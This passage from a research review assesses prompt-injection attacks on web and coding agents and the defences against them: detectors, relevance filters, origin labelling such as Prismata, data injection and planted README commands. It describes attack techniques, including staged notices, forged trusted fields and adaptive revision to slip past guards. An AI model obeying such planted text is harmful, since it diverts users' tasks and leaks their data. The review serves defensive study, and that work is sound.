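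Zhang and colleagues wrote BrowseSafe's attacks for the test. For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues collected most of theirs from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They started with about 1.15 million suspicious pages. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent, and the researchers kept pages that got at least four yes votes out of six. Another model rewrote the surrounding page to protect people's privacy but left the injection unchanged. Each page with an injection is paired with a control, the same page without it. The final set has 38,675 pairs, 32,187 with injections from live pages and the rest from BrowseSafe.

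The pairs allowed the researchers to train a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the difference that an injection makes. Training minimises

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [ BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0) ] + λ Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

x⁺ is the tampered page, x⁻ is its control, and f is the detector's score. The BCE (binary cross-entropy) terms penalise wrong classifications of either page. The last term, weighted by λ, adds a penalty when the tampered page scores less than m above its control. Because the two pages share a topic and layout, the detector can't reduce that penalty by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.

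The results below are for pages in the form of accessibility trees. The other models received only instructions on what to look for.

| Detector | F1 score (out of 100) | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92.98 | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.67 | 19.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.44 | 27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.44 | 4.84% |

BrowseSafe-Guard did even better on raw HTML, where its F1 was 98.29 and it flagged 1.35% of clean pages. It is also small and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run. A false-alarm rate near 6% would still burden an agent that reads 20 pages per task.

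We can learn little from these figures about page-grounded text. Most of the live pages were collected because an existing classifier flagged them or they matched one of 25 text patterns, so injections that looked ordinary enough to escape both are missing. Of the 38,675 injections, 37,095 are explicit, 1,182 are indirect and only 398 are stealthy. In almost a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page are in different languages. The rewriting also changed names and brands on the page but not in the injection, which may have broken some references that tied the two together.

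Chen and colleagues also tested attackers that adapt. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks across seven agents. The researchers then gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts to revise each injection, using the agent's responses as feedback. Success rates rose to between 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% for Kimi K2.

They repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard checking its pages. The guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. After 64 attempts, however, attacks still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the guard. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the guard let the page through. It also lowered the agent's completion of clean tasks from 97.85% to 91.21%. An attacker may not get 64 tries against one user, but could practice on their own copy of a public agent. The guard therefore worked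 well against text its builders had already seen but poorly against text revised to pass it.

### Filters that keep what the task needs

In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to make web agents cheaper to run. Their filter numbers each line of the accessibility tree and gives the tree to a small language model along with the user's request. The model returns the ranges of lines the agent is likely to need. The filter deletes the others and leaves a marker with the number of lines removed. The researchers told the model to keep a line when unsure, because agents completed fewer tasks when it trimmed more aggressively.

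On 330 office-type tasks, an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed 53.6% when it read the full page. When GPT-5-mini filtered the page first, the agent completed 53.2%, read 61% less page text and cost 31% less. Older methods that rank chunks of a page by similarity to the request often did worse. According to Kerboua and colleagues, these methods discarded parts that the request didn't mention but the agent needed to understand the page.

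For the security tests, the researchers combined the filter with a prompt warning the agent about attacks, and compared this with the warning alone. They used 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit. Banner and pop-up attacks told the agent to visit another address. In a third attack, a banner gave the agent a different task similar to the user's. These are the results for GPT-4.1, which completed 51.8% of tasks when there was no attack and no defence:

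| Attack | Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | None | 32.4% | 34.8% |
| Banner | Warning | 32.1% | 39.2% |
| Banner | Filter and warning | 0.9% | 42.1% |
| Pop-up | None | 90.4% | 0% |
| Pop-up | Warning | 73.4% | 0.8% |
| Pop-up | Filter and warning | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar task | None | 66.4% | 5.3% |
| Similar task | Warning | 44.7% | 33.6% |
| Similar task | Filter and warning | 0.9% | 47.4% |

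GPT-4.1 needed the filter, since the warning alone protected it much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted every banner and pop-up with just the warning, so the filter's benefit depends on the agent's model. Deleting text from a page can also stop the agent from using it. In the pop-up tests, the planted instruction was inside the close button, and the filter removed both. The pop-up then stayed on the screen and blocked everything behind it, so the agent was safe but completed almost nothing.

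Some relevance filters rewrite the page instead of shortening it. LCoW (Lee et al., 2025) trains a separate "contextualisation module" to turn a complicated page into a form that is easier for the agent to act on. The module is meant to improve the agent's decisions, not to detect attacks. If it treated a planted comment as useful guidance, the agent might read a paraphrase of the comment with no sign that it came from a visitor.

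Security and relevance filters can make opposite decisions about the same text. Suppose the user wants to know when the museum stays open late. The table shows what each kind of filter should do if it works as designed.

| Text on the museum's page | Security filter | Relevance filter |
|---|---|---|
| A stock command to abandon the user's request | Removes it | Removes it |
| An invitation to join the newsletter | Keeps it, unless it mistakes it for an attack | Removes it |
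| The link to the opening hours | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A planted claim that the late evening follows the café's timetable | Removes it only if it doubts the claim | Probably keeps it |

A relevance filter is good at removing text that is irrelevant to the user's task, and it doesn't need to detect an attack to do so. It can remove even an instruction to do a similar task, because it compares the instruction with the user's actual request. This probably explains why the similar-task attack almost always failed against FocusAgent.

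The planted claim about the café appears to help with the user's request, so it is the kind of text a relevance filter is supposed to keep. Neither kind of filter judges the claim by who wrote it, as a defence based on origin would. A relevance filter that keeps the claim also removes much of the text around it, so the claim makes up more of what the agent reads. The few banner attacks that got past FocusAgent succeeded on almost empty pages, such as an error page, where there was little else to read.

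## The case that origin, not plausibility, should decide what an agent obeys

The planted comment about the museum's café can get past both kinds of filter because they judge its wording, which the attacker chooses. Anyone who can post on the page can read it first and revise a comment until it fits, but they can't change the fact that a visitor wrote it. Some researchers therefore want the software around the model to track who wrote each part of a page and limit what that part can make the agent do, however sensible it sounds.

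Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models judge plausibility poorly. The researchers gave models fabricated reasoning written in the models' own style, so that a model would treat it as its own. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Training an agent to spot weak arguments would have done little against this attack, because the quality of the argument hardly affected whether the attack succeeded.

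*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences an agent, places the danger both in the content itself and in its influence on the agent's actions. The café comment is harmless as a remark but becomes an attack when it makes the agent click something the user's request did not call for.

### What a web address can tell

Browsers already use a form of origin tracking. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin (the protocol, host name and port in the page's address) can't read data from another. An agent can accidentally bypass this rule because it remembers what it read on one site when it types into the next.

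*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard that labels everything the agent reads with the origin of its page. The label carries over to any text the agent generates from that data. Before the agent writes that text into a page with a different origin, the guard stops it and asks the user. On the researchers' own benchmark of mostly synthetic pages, the guard cut violations to zero and added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time.

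This would stop a planted comment from making the agent copy payment details from a shop into a stranger's form. It wouldn't stop the detour to the café menu, because the visitor's comment and the museum's opening hours come from the same web address. To prevent the detour, the labels have to distinguish between authors on a single page.

### How Prismata divides a page

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does this on existing sites without help from their developers. Its main difficulty is that a web agent's actions have no fixed meaning. A command to click element 101 might buy a kettle, post a comment or reset a password, depending on the page. Software must read the page to tell which, and the page may contain the attacker's text. Earlier defences such as CaMeL avoided this by planning an agent's actions before it read anything untrusted. They relied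 on tools with clear names and functions, such as one that sends an email, whereas a browsing agent can't list its clicks in advance.

Prismata relies on the way developers build pages. A page is a tree of nested containers, and a single path leads from the root of the tree to any button, link or form field. Most of what lies on that path is the site's own layout code. Prismata uses the path in four operations:

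1. A language model reads only the user's request and decides whose content the task needs. The possible authors are the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers.
2. For each button, link or field, a model reads the user's request and the path to that element, and decides whether the task requires it. Villa and colleagues call this the action gate.
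3. A model also works down the path one level at a time and labels each level's author before it sees what is inside. A heading such as "Reviews" marks everything beneath it as written by users.
4. Ordinary code then removes outside content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. It disables elements that the task doesn't require and checks each of the agent's actions before the browser carries it out.

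The labelling in the third operation, called Biba parsing, follows a 1977 security model by K. J. Biba. Its two rules are that a trusted process must not read less trustworthy information and that an untrusted one must not alter anything more trustworthy. In Prismata, this means that a container's label is final before the model reads its contents, and nothing inside can have more privileges than the container. The permission for an element e is

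cap(e, task) = min( cap_gate(e, task), cap_biba(e, task) )

so the stricter of the two judgments applies. An attacker who wants the agent to use a forbidden button has to corrupt both.

That is possible only if the planted text lies on the path to the button and nothing earlier on the path reveals that outside content is coming. Villa and colleagues looked for such places on 5,664 pages, half from a public web archive and half from recorded browsing tasks. They found 90,408 pieces of outside content, of which only 1,086 contained anything an agent could click or fill in. Of those, 94 had nothing before them to reveal that outside content was coming. Ordinary links, which change nothing on a well-built site when followed, made up 79 of the 94, leaving 15 pieces.

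Language models did the labelling for this count, so their mistakes affect it. An attacker also chooses places deliberately and may need only one of the 15. Discounting the links is optimistic too, because a WebTrap-style attack can lead an agent from one planted notice to the next through harmless links.

### A shop page under these rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a blue kettle in the basket of an online kitchenware shop. The product page has the shop's own menus and buttons, customer reviews, and an advert for a cookery course. If Prismata labels everything correctly, the agent's permissions look like this:

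| Part of the page | Author | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to basket" button | Shop | Yes | Yes, the task needs it |
| Link to the account settings | Shop | Yes | No, the task doesn't need it |
| Customer review | Customer | No | No |
| "Helpful" button inside the review | Shop | No | No, it inherits the review's label |
| Advert for the cookery course | Advertiser | No | No |

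If the user asks for the kettle that customers find quietest, the reviews stay on the page as read-only text, so the agent can take them into account but can't click anything inside them.

Now suppose a customer posts a review that quotes the page's title, gives the kettle's correct price and claims that shoppers must open the newsletter page before the basket will work. The accurate details might make a filter or an unprotected agent more likely to accept the last claim. Under Prismata, they don't affect the review's label, because the label comes from the container around the review and is final before any model reads the review.

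The newsletter link is in the shop's footer, and the path to it doesn't pass through the review, so the review doesn't affect how the action gate treats the link. The gate compares the link with the request to buy a kettle and disables it. If the agent believes the review and tries to click, the code blocks the click. Prismata repeats the labelling after every action and always starts from the user's original request, so a false claim that the agent remembers from an earlier page can't widen its permissions.

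The review can still mislead an agent that has to read it. If a seller's friends write that a noisy kettle is quiet, an agent looking for a quiet one may buy it. Villa and colleagues exclude such cases because the agent does nothing beyond its task, and they regard fake reviews as a problem for the platform's moderators. The same gap exists for a detour through a link that the gate classifies as relevant. Letting the museum agent use the café link would allow the planted detour, but disabling the link would also block an honest notice about late opening on café nights.

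### What Prismata's tests measured

The main tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, with an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, falsely announced that the task was complete or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking it, so the success rates are not comparable with the end-to-end figures from WASP. The success rates are averages over three runs.

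| Attack | Success without Prismata | Success with Prismata | User's task completed without Prismata | User's task completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

The average success rate of the three attacks fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Removing the pop-ups also let the agent complete nearly as many tasks under attack as on clean pages. In a smaller set of tests with attacks adapted to the defence, the attacks' success rates fell from 65–100% to zero.

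Pop-ups are fairly easy for this defence to handle, because the user's task seldom requires an advertiser's overlay. The agent also ignored some of the attacks by itself, so the drop in attack success overstates how often Prismata removed or restricted the planted content. It did so in 93.1% of cases on average.

The WASP results are weak evidence of how well Prismata works, because only one of 42 attacks succeeded without it. That was one of 21 with one user task and none of 21 with the other. With Prismata, none succeeded with either task. The WASP set-up also let the agent go straight to an address, an action that doesn't name an element on the page. The security argument by Villa and colleagues depends on every action naming one, because Prismata uses the named element to look up the permission.

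To check the labels, a security expert spent about 20 hours labelling 20 pages by hand. The researchers then compared which elements would remain usable or readable under the expert's labels and under each model's. For GPT-5.4-nano, the expert agreed with 98.69% of the elements the model let through, but the model let through only 82.69% of those the expert would have kept. The model therefore erred towards blocking and sometimes removed elements the agent might need. The researchers acknowledge that an average also hides the worst case, because one wrong label on an important button could be enough for an attack.

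Villa and colleagues admit other limits. Prismata handles text but not screenshots, so it doesn't protect against instructions inside images. It works on a captured copy of the page, and the live page can change before the agent acts. The agent won't see new content until the next capture, but a change to an element it is about to click could still matter, as it would for any web agent. Some tasks require the agent to act on outside content with full permissions, and the researchers suggest giving these to a separate, quarantined agent. Labelling raised the model costs of a 20-task run from $1.105 to $1.623, even with heavy reuse of earlier labels.

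### When attackers imitate the label

Labelling text by origin doesn't help if the label is also text in the model's input. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that give the agent no instructions. The planted text imitates the format software uses to list trusted details, such as the author of a comment or the identifier of a button. The model then misreads part of a stranger's comment as a separate entry from someone it trusts.

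The researchers write the effect as

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The attacker's text belongs to a page's untrusted data, such as the body of a comment, but the model responds almost as if it were in trusted data, such as an author's name. The agent keeps working on the user's task throughout, so a check for strange goals or commands finds little.

Choi and colleagues tested six models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On structured records such as emails, calendar entries and comments, the attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. On lists of web page elements, which the researchers generated for the test, the attacks succeeded in 33.3% to 100% of cases, including every case for both OpenAI models. The attacks didn't have to imitate the layout exactly, because a language model, unlike a conventional program, tolerates approximate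 formatting.

The attack could also make three real products, Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, click the wrong element while summarising customer reviews. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission, but its message didn't name the element it was about to click. ChatGPT Atlas resisted because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. In tests with lists of web page elements, random identifiers stopped every attack unless the attacker had the right identifier, in which case 60% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

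The researchers tested other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use email, banking, travel and messaging tools rather than a browser. GPT-5.2 already resisted ordinary planted instructions, which succeeded in only 0.2% of cases, but data injection succeeded in 49.1%. A classifier that screened the input caught none of the 108 data injections. A second model that checked whether actions matched the user's request still let 45.4% succeed. The defences in the table below did better, though the most secure one made the agent much less useful.

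| Defence | Data injection succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules about permitted tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of data origins | 0% | 36.5% |

With strict tracking, CaMeL labels data by source and also follows its indirect influence on later steps. A less strict version let 23.1% of attacks succeed, partly because an apparent bug dropped the labels when a model extracted values from a longer text.

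These results support origin labels that software assigns and checks outside the model. A skilled commenter can forge a comment's author if it is a field that the model reads. If the platform's database supplies the author and code checks it before an action, the forgery may mislead the model without passing the check. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes this kind of check for private data, so that a manipulated model can't approve its own disclosures.

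Prismata meets part of this requirement, since its code looks up each element's permission in its own table. Villa and colleagues did not test it against forged identifiers. Its design would prevent a forged entry in a readable review from unlocking the account settings. But if the user has asked the agent to buy a kettle, the entry might make the agent press "Add to basket" for the wrong one, and the code would allow it because both the action and the button are permitted.

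### Labels that are missing, lost or too generous

No universal standard requires websites to mark which text their users wrote. Prismata infers this from headings, accessibility labels and the names that developers give to containers. Villa and colleagues note that accessibility rules and search engines encourage sites to provide such clues, but they describe their own labelling as heuristic and suggest that sites could adopt standard labels. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) lists cross-service provenance and identity systems among the open problems.

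Labels must also carry over when the agent rewrites what it has read. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, a summary of a low-trust email is also low-trust, and so is any step that runs because of something in that email. Without such a rule, a planted claim would lose its label as soon as the agent copied it into its notes.

Over a long task, the rule can restrict almost everything. After ten pages, the agent's next step may depend on text by the shop, its customers and several advertisers, so that step carries all their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that tracking information precisely through a model's output is still difficult. It also finds that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the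 loss of usefulness. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) warns that an agent that refuses every ambiguous case may look safe on benchmarks that count only violations but help its user little.

Refusing to follow untrusted text isn't a good default, because an agent may have to follow a README to set up a piece of software. But trusting the README because it comes from the project's maintainers would also mean trusting any sentence that a contributor slipped into an accepted change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation or an authenticated maintainer could justify looser but carefully limited rules. A signature would show who approved the file, but not whether they had noticed every line.

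Origin labels are weakest when the site itself is the attacker. Prismata assumes an honest site with hostile users or advertisers. Wang and colleagues treat a fully compromised page as if the attacker owned it, because the attacker then has the same control as an owner. Site operators had placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, so this situation isn't rare, though many of those injections were defensive. The operator of a hostile site writes the page's text as well as the headings, container names and button labels that Prismata uses to work out what each element does. The action gate would still compare every button with the user's request, but the operator could put the label "Opening hours" on a button that deletes an account.

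## How much does the page's own wording add?

An attacker who cites a page's real title and links may persuade more agents than one who pastes in a stock command. To measure the difference, researchers would need to compare two planted texts that differ only in whether they borrow details from the page. The attacks in the main studies also differ in length, tone, placement and the number of planted notices, so none of these studies makes that comparison. The published results still put an upper limit on how much of an attack's success the borrowed details can explain.

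### What WebTrap's ablation removed

Liu and colleagues removed one of WebTrap's three notices at a time and ran the attack on the 24 long GitLab cases. The opening notice only gives directions, the middle one presents the attacker's goal as a prerequisite, and the final one, at the entrance to the restricted area, tells the agent to carry out that goal and return. "Best of three" counts a case as a success if any of three attempts succeeds.

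| Version | Attacker's goal completed, best of three | Attacker's goal completed, single run | Attacker's goal started, single run | User's task completed, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three notices | 91.67% | 66.67% | 95.83% | 75.00% |
| No opening notice | 50.00% | 33.33% | 33.33% | 12.50% |
| No middle notice | 62.50% | 37.50% | 37.50% | 16.67% |
| No final notice | 25.00% | 12.50% | 16.67% | 0.00% |

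Removing the final notice reduced the attack's success the most, which is unsurprising because that notice contains the instructions for the attacker's goal. Removing the opening notice cut best-of-three success from 22 cases to 12, even though that notice never mentions the goal. The opening notice contains only directions and a reason drawn from the page, but the drop isn't clear evidence for page grounding, because an agent that never receives the directions may not reach the page with the middle notice. In the single run without the opening notice, agents started on the attacker's goal in eight cases and finished it in all eight, so the attack failed only when agents never started on the goal.

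The last column of the table is hard to explain. Agents completed 95.83% of the user's tasks on a clean site, and an agent that no notice has diverted should do about as well. Yet without the final notice, none of the 24 agents completed the user's task, even though 20 of them never started on the attacker's goal. The remaining notices may have led agents into steps from which they didn't recover. Liu and colleagues also count runs with model errors or missing records as failures, which would lower the success rates of both the attack and the user's task. They don't say how many runs this affected, so the ablation may exaggerate how much each notice contributes.

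Every version in the table kept the page-based wording in its remaining notices. The researchers also required each notice to be written like a system message and wrapped the text to look like one. Ye and colleagues' experiments on style suggest that this imitation alone could persuade a model. The ablation can't separate the effect of the imitation from that of the borrowed titles and links.

### Page knowledge and task knowledge

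Liu and colleagues compared WebTrap with attacks whose writers knew different things. All of them knew the attacker's goal and the route to the restricted area. The table shows how many of the 24 long GitLab cases each attack completed in a single run. The last column is a 95% confidence interval from the Wilson formula, which Liu and colleagues use for their main estimates:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

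where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96.

| Attack | What else its writer knew | Cases completed | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicAttack | The page's content | 1 | 4.17% | 0.7% to 20.2% |
| Fixed template | Nothing | 8 | 33.33% | 18.0% to 53.3% |
| Combined Attack | Nothing | 9 | 37.50% | 21.2% to 57.3% |
| Fixed template naming the user's task | The user's exact task | 14 | 58.33% | 38.8% to 75.5% |
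| WebTrap | The content of the pages in the user area | 16 | 66.67% | 46.7% to 82.0% |

The Combined Attack uses stock phrases claiming that the user has changed their mind, without using the page's content. It completed nine cases, while TopicAttack, whose generator reads the page, completed one, so access to the page is not enough to make an attack work.

However, TopicAttack is a poor test of page grounding because its invented conversation may look odd on a travel site. One attack may also be better written than the other, since GPT-4o wrote TopicAttack's text and Hermes 4 405B wrote WebTrap's. TopicAttack also used a single block of text, while WebTrap spread its text over three pages.

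The two template attacks are a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in whether the attacker knows the user's task. Knowing the task raised the number of successful cases from 8 to 14. Similarly, in an earlier test in WASP, the planted text diverted GPT-4o less often when it no longer mentioned the user's task. These results might suggest that an attacker gains more from knowing the task than from seeing the page.

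But the advantage nearly disappears in Liu and colleagues' larger set of runs, which covers 42 GitLab and Reddit cases with three attempts at each. On long tasks, agents completed the attacker's goal in 33 of 126 runs when the template named the user's task and in 30 when it didn't. On medium tasks, they did so in 12 runs when it named the task and 18 when it didn't. The single-run gap on GitLab is therefore weak evidence that knowing the user's task helps the attacker.

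The evidence that WebTrap outperforms the templates is stronger. It completed the attacker's goal in 72 of the 126 long runs and 63 of the 126 medium ones. In the folder tests, WebTrap completed 11 of the 20 cases, while four rival attacks completed none, even with three attempts at each. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent had to email a file at the end, which was not part of the user's task, so the rivals could divert the agent but not get it to finish the attack. WebTrap clearly improves on a fixed template, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from page grounding and how much from its other techniques.

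### The length of the path

Navigation depth may explain some of the success that an attacker would credit to good wording. A template's wording changes little between short and long tasks, so a change in its results must come mainly from something else. The table gives single-run results, out of 24 cases, for GitLab tasks that need six, eight or ten steps through the user area.

| Attack and outcome | 6 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps |
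|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, goal started | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| Fixed template, goal completed | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Combined Attack, goal completed | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| WebTrap, goal started | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| WebTrap, goal completed | 12 | 14 | 16 |

On ten-step tasks, the fixed template diverted almost as many agents as WebTrap did. In the web runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, agents also left the user's path at about the same point, on average at step 5.45 with the template and step 5.50 with WebTrap. On long tasks, WebTrap's advantage was mostly that more of the diverted agents completed the attacker's goal.

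On six-step tasks, WebTrap diverted 18 agents and the template diverted 8. Any effect of page grounding would be easiest to see here, because task length contributes less to the attack's success. But the staged notices and official tone could also produce this gap.

Liu and colleagues' folder tests support the depth explanation. As agents went deeper, they became more inclined to keep going and less sure of a correct path. Several kinds of attack also succeeded more often at greater depth.

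The two tendencies don't obviously favour the attacker at every stage. An agent that tends to continue should also keep to the user's path until something diverts it. Liu and colleagues suggest that growing doubt about the path makes the first diversion easier, and that momentum then keeps the agent on the attacker's route. This sequence is plausible, but they measured each tendency separately and have not shown it directly. Longer tasks also expose agents to more pages, which gives them more chances to come across planted text.

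### Text that follows from the user's task

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, varied how closely planted text fits the user's task. They used Agent-E, a web agent, with GPT-4o writing the plan and another model carrying out the steps in a browser. The attackers could insert steps into the stored plan but could not change the web pages or the user's request.

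The researchers compared three kinds of inserted step. In the example of the museum's late evening, an unrelated step might tell the agent to open the newsletter page. A task-aligned step would make the same request but mention the museum. A context-chained step would connect the newsletter to the late evening, for example by claiming that the newsletter lists the café's hours and that the late evening depends on them.

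For attacks that sent a user's private data to an outside site, unrelated steps never succeeded, task-aligned steps succeeded 35.6% of the time, and context-chained steps succeeded 53.3% of the time. The gain from chaining, given in the abstract as a "17.7% increase", is 17.7 percentage points, so chaining made the attack about one and a half times as successful.

The sample was small, and its size is uncertain. The stated design has 15 test cases with five runs each, or 75 runs, but no whole number of successes out of 75 gives 35.6%. Successes of 16 and 24 out of 45 give exactly the two published rates. With 45 runs for each version, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +38 points, and repeated runs of the same case would widen it further. The gain from chaining is therefore plausible, but this comparison does not firmly establish it.

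A separate test with 45 browsing tasks found larger gaps. Both agents' prompts included instructions to guard against injections. On Agent-E, task-aligned steps succeeded 20.6% of the time and context-chained steps 46%. On Browser-use, which has no separate planner, the rates were 31% and 63%, and even unrelated steps succeeded 19% of the time. These results make it more likely that a believable link between the user's goal and the attacker's helps the attacker.

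How much a closer fit helped also depended on whether the agent could check the claim. When attackers wanted Agent-E to state a false fact, unrelated steps never worked and task-aligned steps worked 18.7% of the time. When they wanted it to favour a particular opinion, unrelated steps worked 70.7% of the time and task-aligned steps 94.7%. An agent can easily check a planted claim about a museum's usual closing time against the page, but not a recommendation to visit the café first.

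Patlan and colleagues' results support WebTrap's claim of necessity more than its use of the page's content. Their attackers wrote steps to fit the user's task and placed them in the agent's own plan, which the agent has more reason to trust than a visitor's comment. Neither condition shows what happens when a comment mentions links on the same page.

### Native-looking text, pop-ups and adverts

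In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several places to plant text on a page. They built nine working copies of sites such as GitHub, YouTube and Walmart and tested agents based on eight models, with 100 attacks on each site for each model. An attack succeeded only if the attacker's change, such as an unauthorised message, remained in the site's final state. They also recorded whether the agent clicked the first planted link or button.

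Ordinary page text, such as a forum post or a support message, matched the look of its surroundings and was written to seem relevant to the task. Pop-ups covered the page, and banners showed a warning beside the normal content. Adverts appeared in a sponsored slot and offered help or a shortcut. The first two columns of figures are Huang and colleagues' totals across all runs, and the last is the simple average of their results for the eight models.

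| Form of planted text | First link clicked | Attack succeeded | Average success across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page text | 25.8% | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| Pop-up | 52.4% | 17.1% | 16.5% |
| Banner | 47.0% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Advert | 34.6% | 13.9% | 12.3% |

Text that blended in with the page attracted the fewest clicks and did not succeed more often than pop-ups or banners. But it had about three successes for every five clicks, compared with one for every three for pop-ups. This could mean that agents that accepted native-looking text were less likely to abandon the attacker's goal later. These ratios are rough because some attacks succeeded without a recorded click.

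No single ranking of the four forms applies to all the models. GLM-4.6V-Flash clicked native-looking text more often than any other form, at 69.2%. It completed the attacker's goal 15.4% of the time with native-looking text and 8.4% with pop-ups. Qwen3-VL never clicked native-looking text but clicked 69.2% of pop-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attacker's goal 9.8% of the time with native-looking text and 24.5% with banners. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol resisted all four forms in nearly every case, so their results don't show which form works better.

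The comparison has two further weaknesses. Huang and colleagues' automated attacker learned from earlier attempts and chose which form to try next, so the forms didn't face the same mix of tasks and goals. The researchers also gave no confidence intervals for the four forms. When they repeated the whole evaluation three times with Qwen3-VL, overall success was 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%, so differences of one or two points between forms are too small to interpret.

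Huang and colleagues also tested whether rewriting its attacks helped their attacker. The rewrites changed wording as well as details such as timing and appearance. Without new rewrites, success against Qwen3-VL fell from 14.6% to 12.0%, and clicks on the first link barely changed, at 41.2% compared with 41.1%. That drop is within the range of the three repeated runs. Rewriting had no clear effect here, but the attacker had to keep a fixed instruction in every version and could not freely rewrite its attacks to fit the page.

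The AdInject adverts come closer to a test of wording, because the tailored and untailored text appeared in the same slot. But the tailoring relied on guesses about what visitors wanted, so the extra clicks it produced are better evidence that relevance to the visitor helps than that references to the page do.

### README files

Page grounding is harder to measure in READMEs, because a direct command that looks abrupt in a comment on a museum's page is normal in a list of installation steps.

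In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents treat such commands. Their benchmark, ReadSecBench, contains 500 README files from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, split evenly across five programming languages. They inserted instructions to send a private file to an outsider, then gave these READMEs to a computer-controlling agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. They counted an attack as successful only if the data reached an outside server. For each experiment, they drew 200 files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results.

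The highest success rate was 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89% if it came from a single sample of 200 files. The model is from early 2025, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents, but the differences between conditions are still relevant to how wording affects these attacks.

In README files, direct commands succeeded most often. Suggestions led to more refusals, and the agent often skipped them as optional, according to its logs. Requests worded as teamwork or company policy fell in between. On web pages, however, Shapira and colleagues saw Operator give fewer warnings about recommendations than about commands. The agents and tasks differed, but the results suggest that planted text blends in by matching the type of document, which in a README means using commands.

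Injections succeeded more often when the instruction was in a file one or two links away from the README than when it was in the README itself, and success declined with more links. Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow at most one level of links, but in their own results one link was enough to raise success. The breakdown by action has only seven trials at each depth, too few to establish a trend for any single action. Copying a file to another computer, for instance, succeeded in six of seven trials with no link, all seven with two links and four with five.

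Shell commands and instructions to use an ordinary application had similar success rates. Requests to email the file succeeded far less often and drew many more refusals. Kao and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat sending messages as risky, but not equivalent file operations. All three versions had the same attacker goal, so the choice of action mattered at least as much as any fit with the README.

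In ReadSecBench, the position of the inserted text in the README made little difference, and neither did its share of the file's length. The agent seems to have treated the whole README as a source of instructions. If so, references to the surrounding text would add little. But every inserted passage was meant to be plausible, and reviewers checked each one. The benchmark had no condition that used irrelevant text, so it can't show how much the plausibility contributed.

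Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people to review three README files each and suggest improvements. None identified the planted instruction as a security threat, though in 40% of the 45 reviews they criticised only the grammar or odd phrasing. With 15 participants, as many as 20% of such readers could still notice the threat. The reviewers were asked about clarity and security was not mentioned, so people looking for an attack might do better.

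### How the user's request changes exposure

An attacker doesn't need persuasive wording if the user's request leads the agent to the planted material. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Beyond the Payload* by keeping the poisoned files fixed and varying the user's request. They put malicious code in the configuration or test files of 20 real software projects, not in the READMEs. The code tried to send a secret to a server they controlled.

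The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 on each project, using every combination of four types of request, four ways of wording the request, three sets of standing rules for the agent and two ways of hiding the code, for a total of 1,920 runs.

| User's request | Poisoned file | Attack succeeded | 95% interval |
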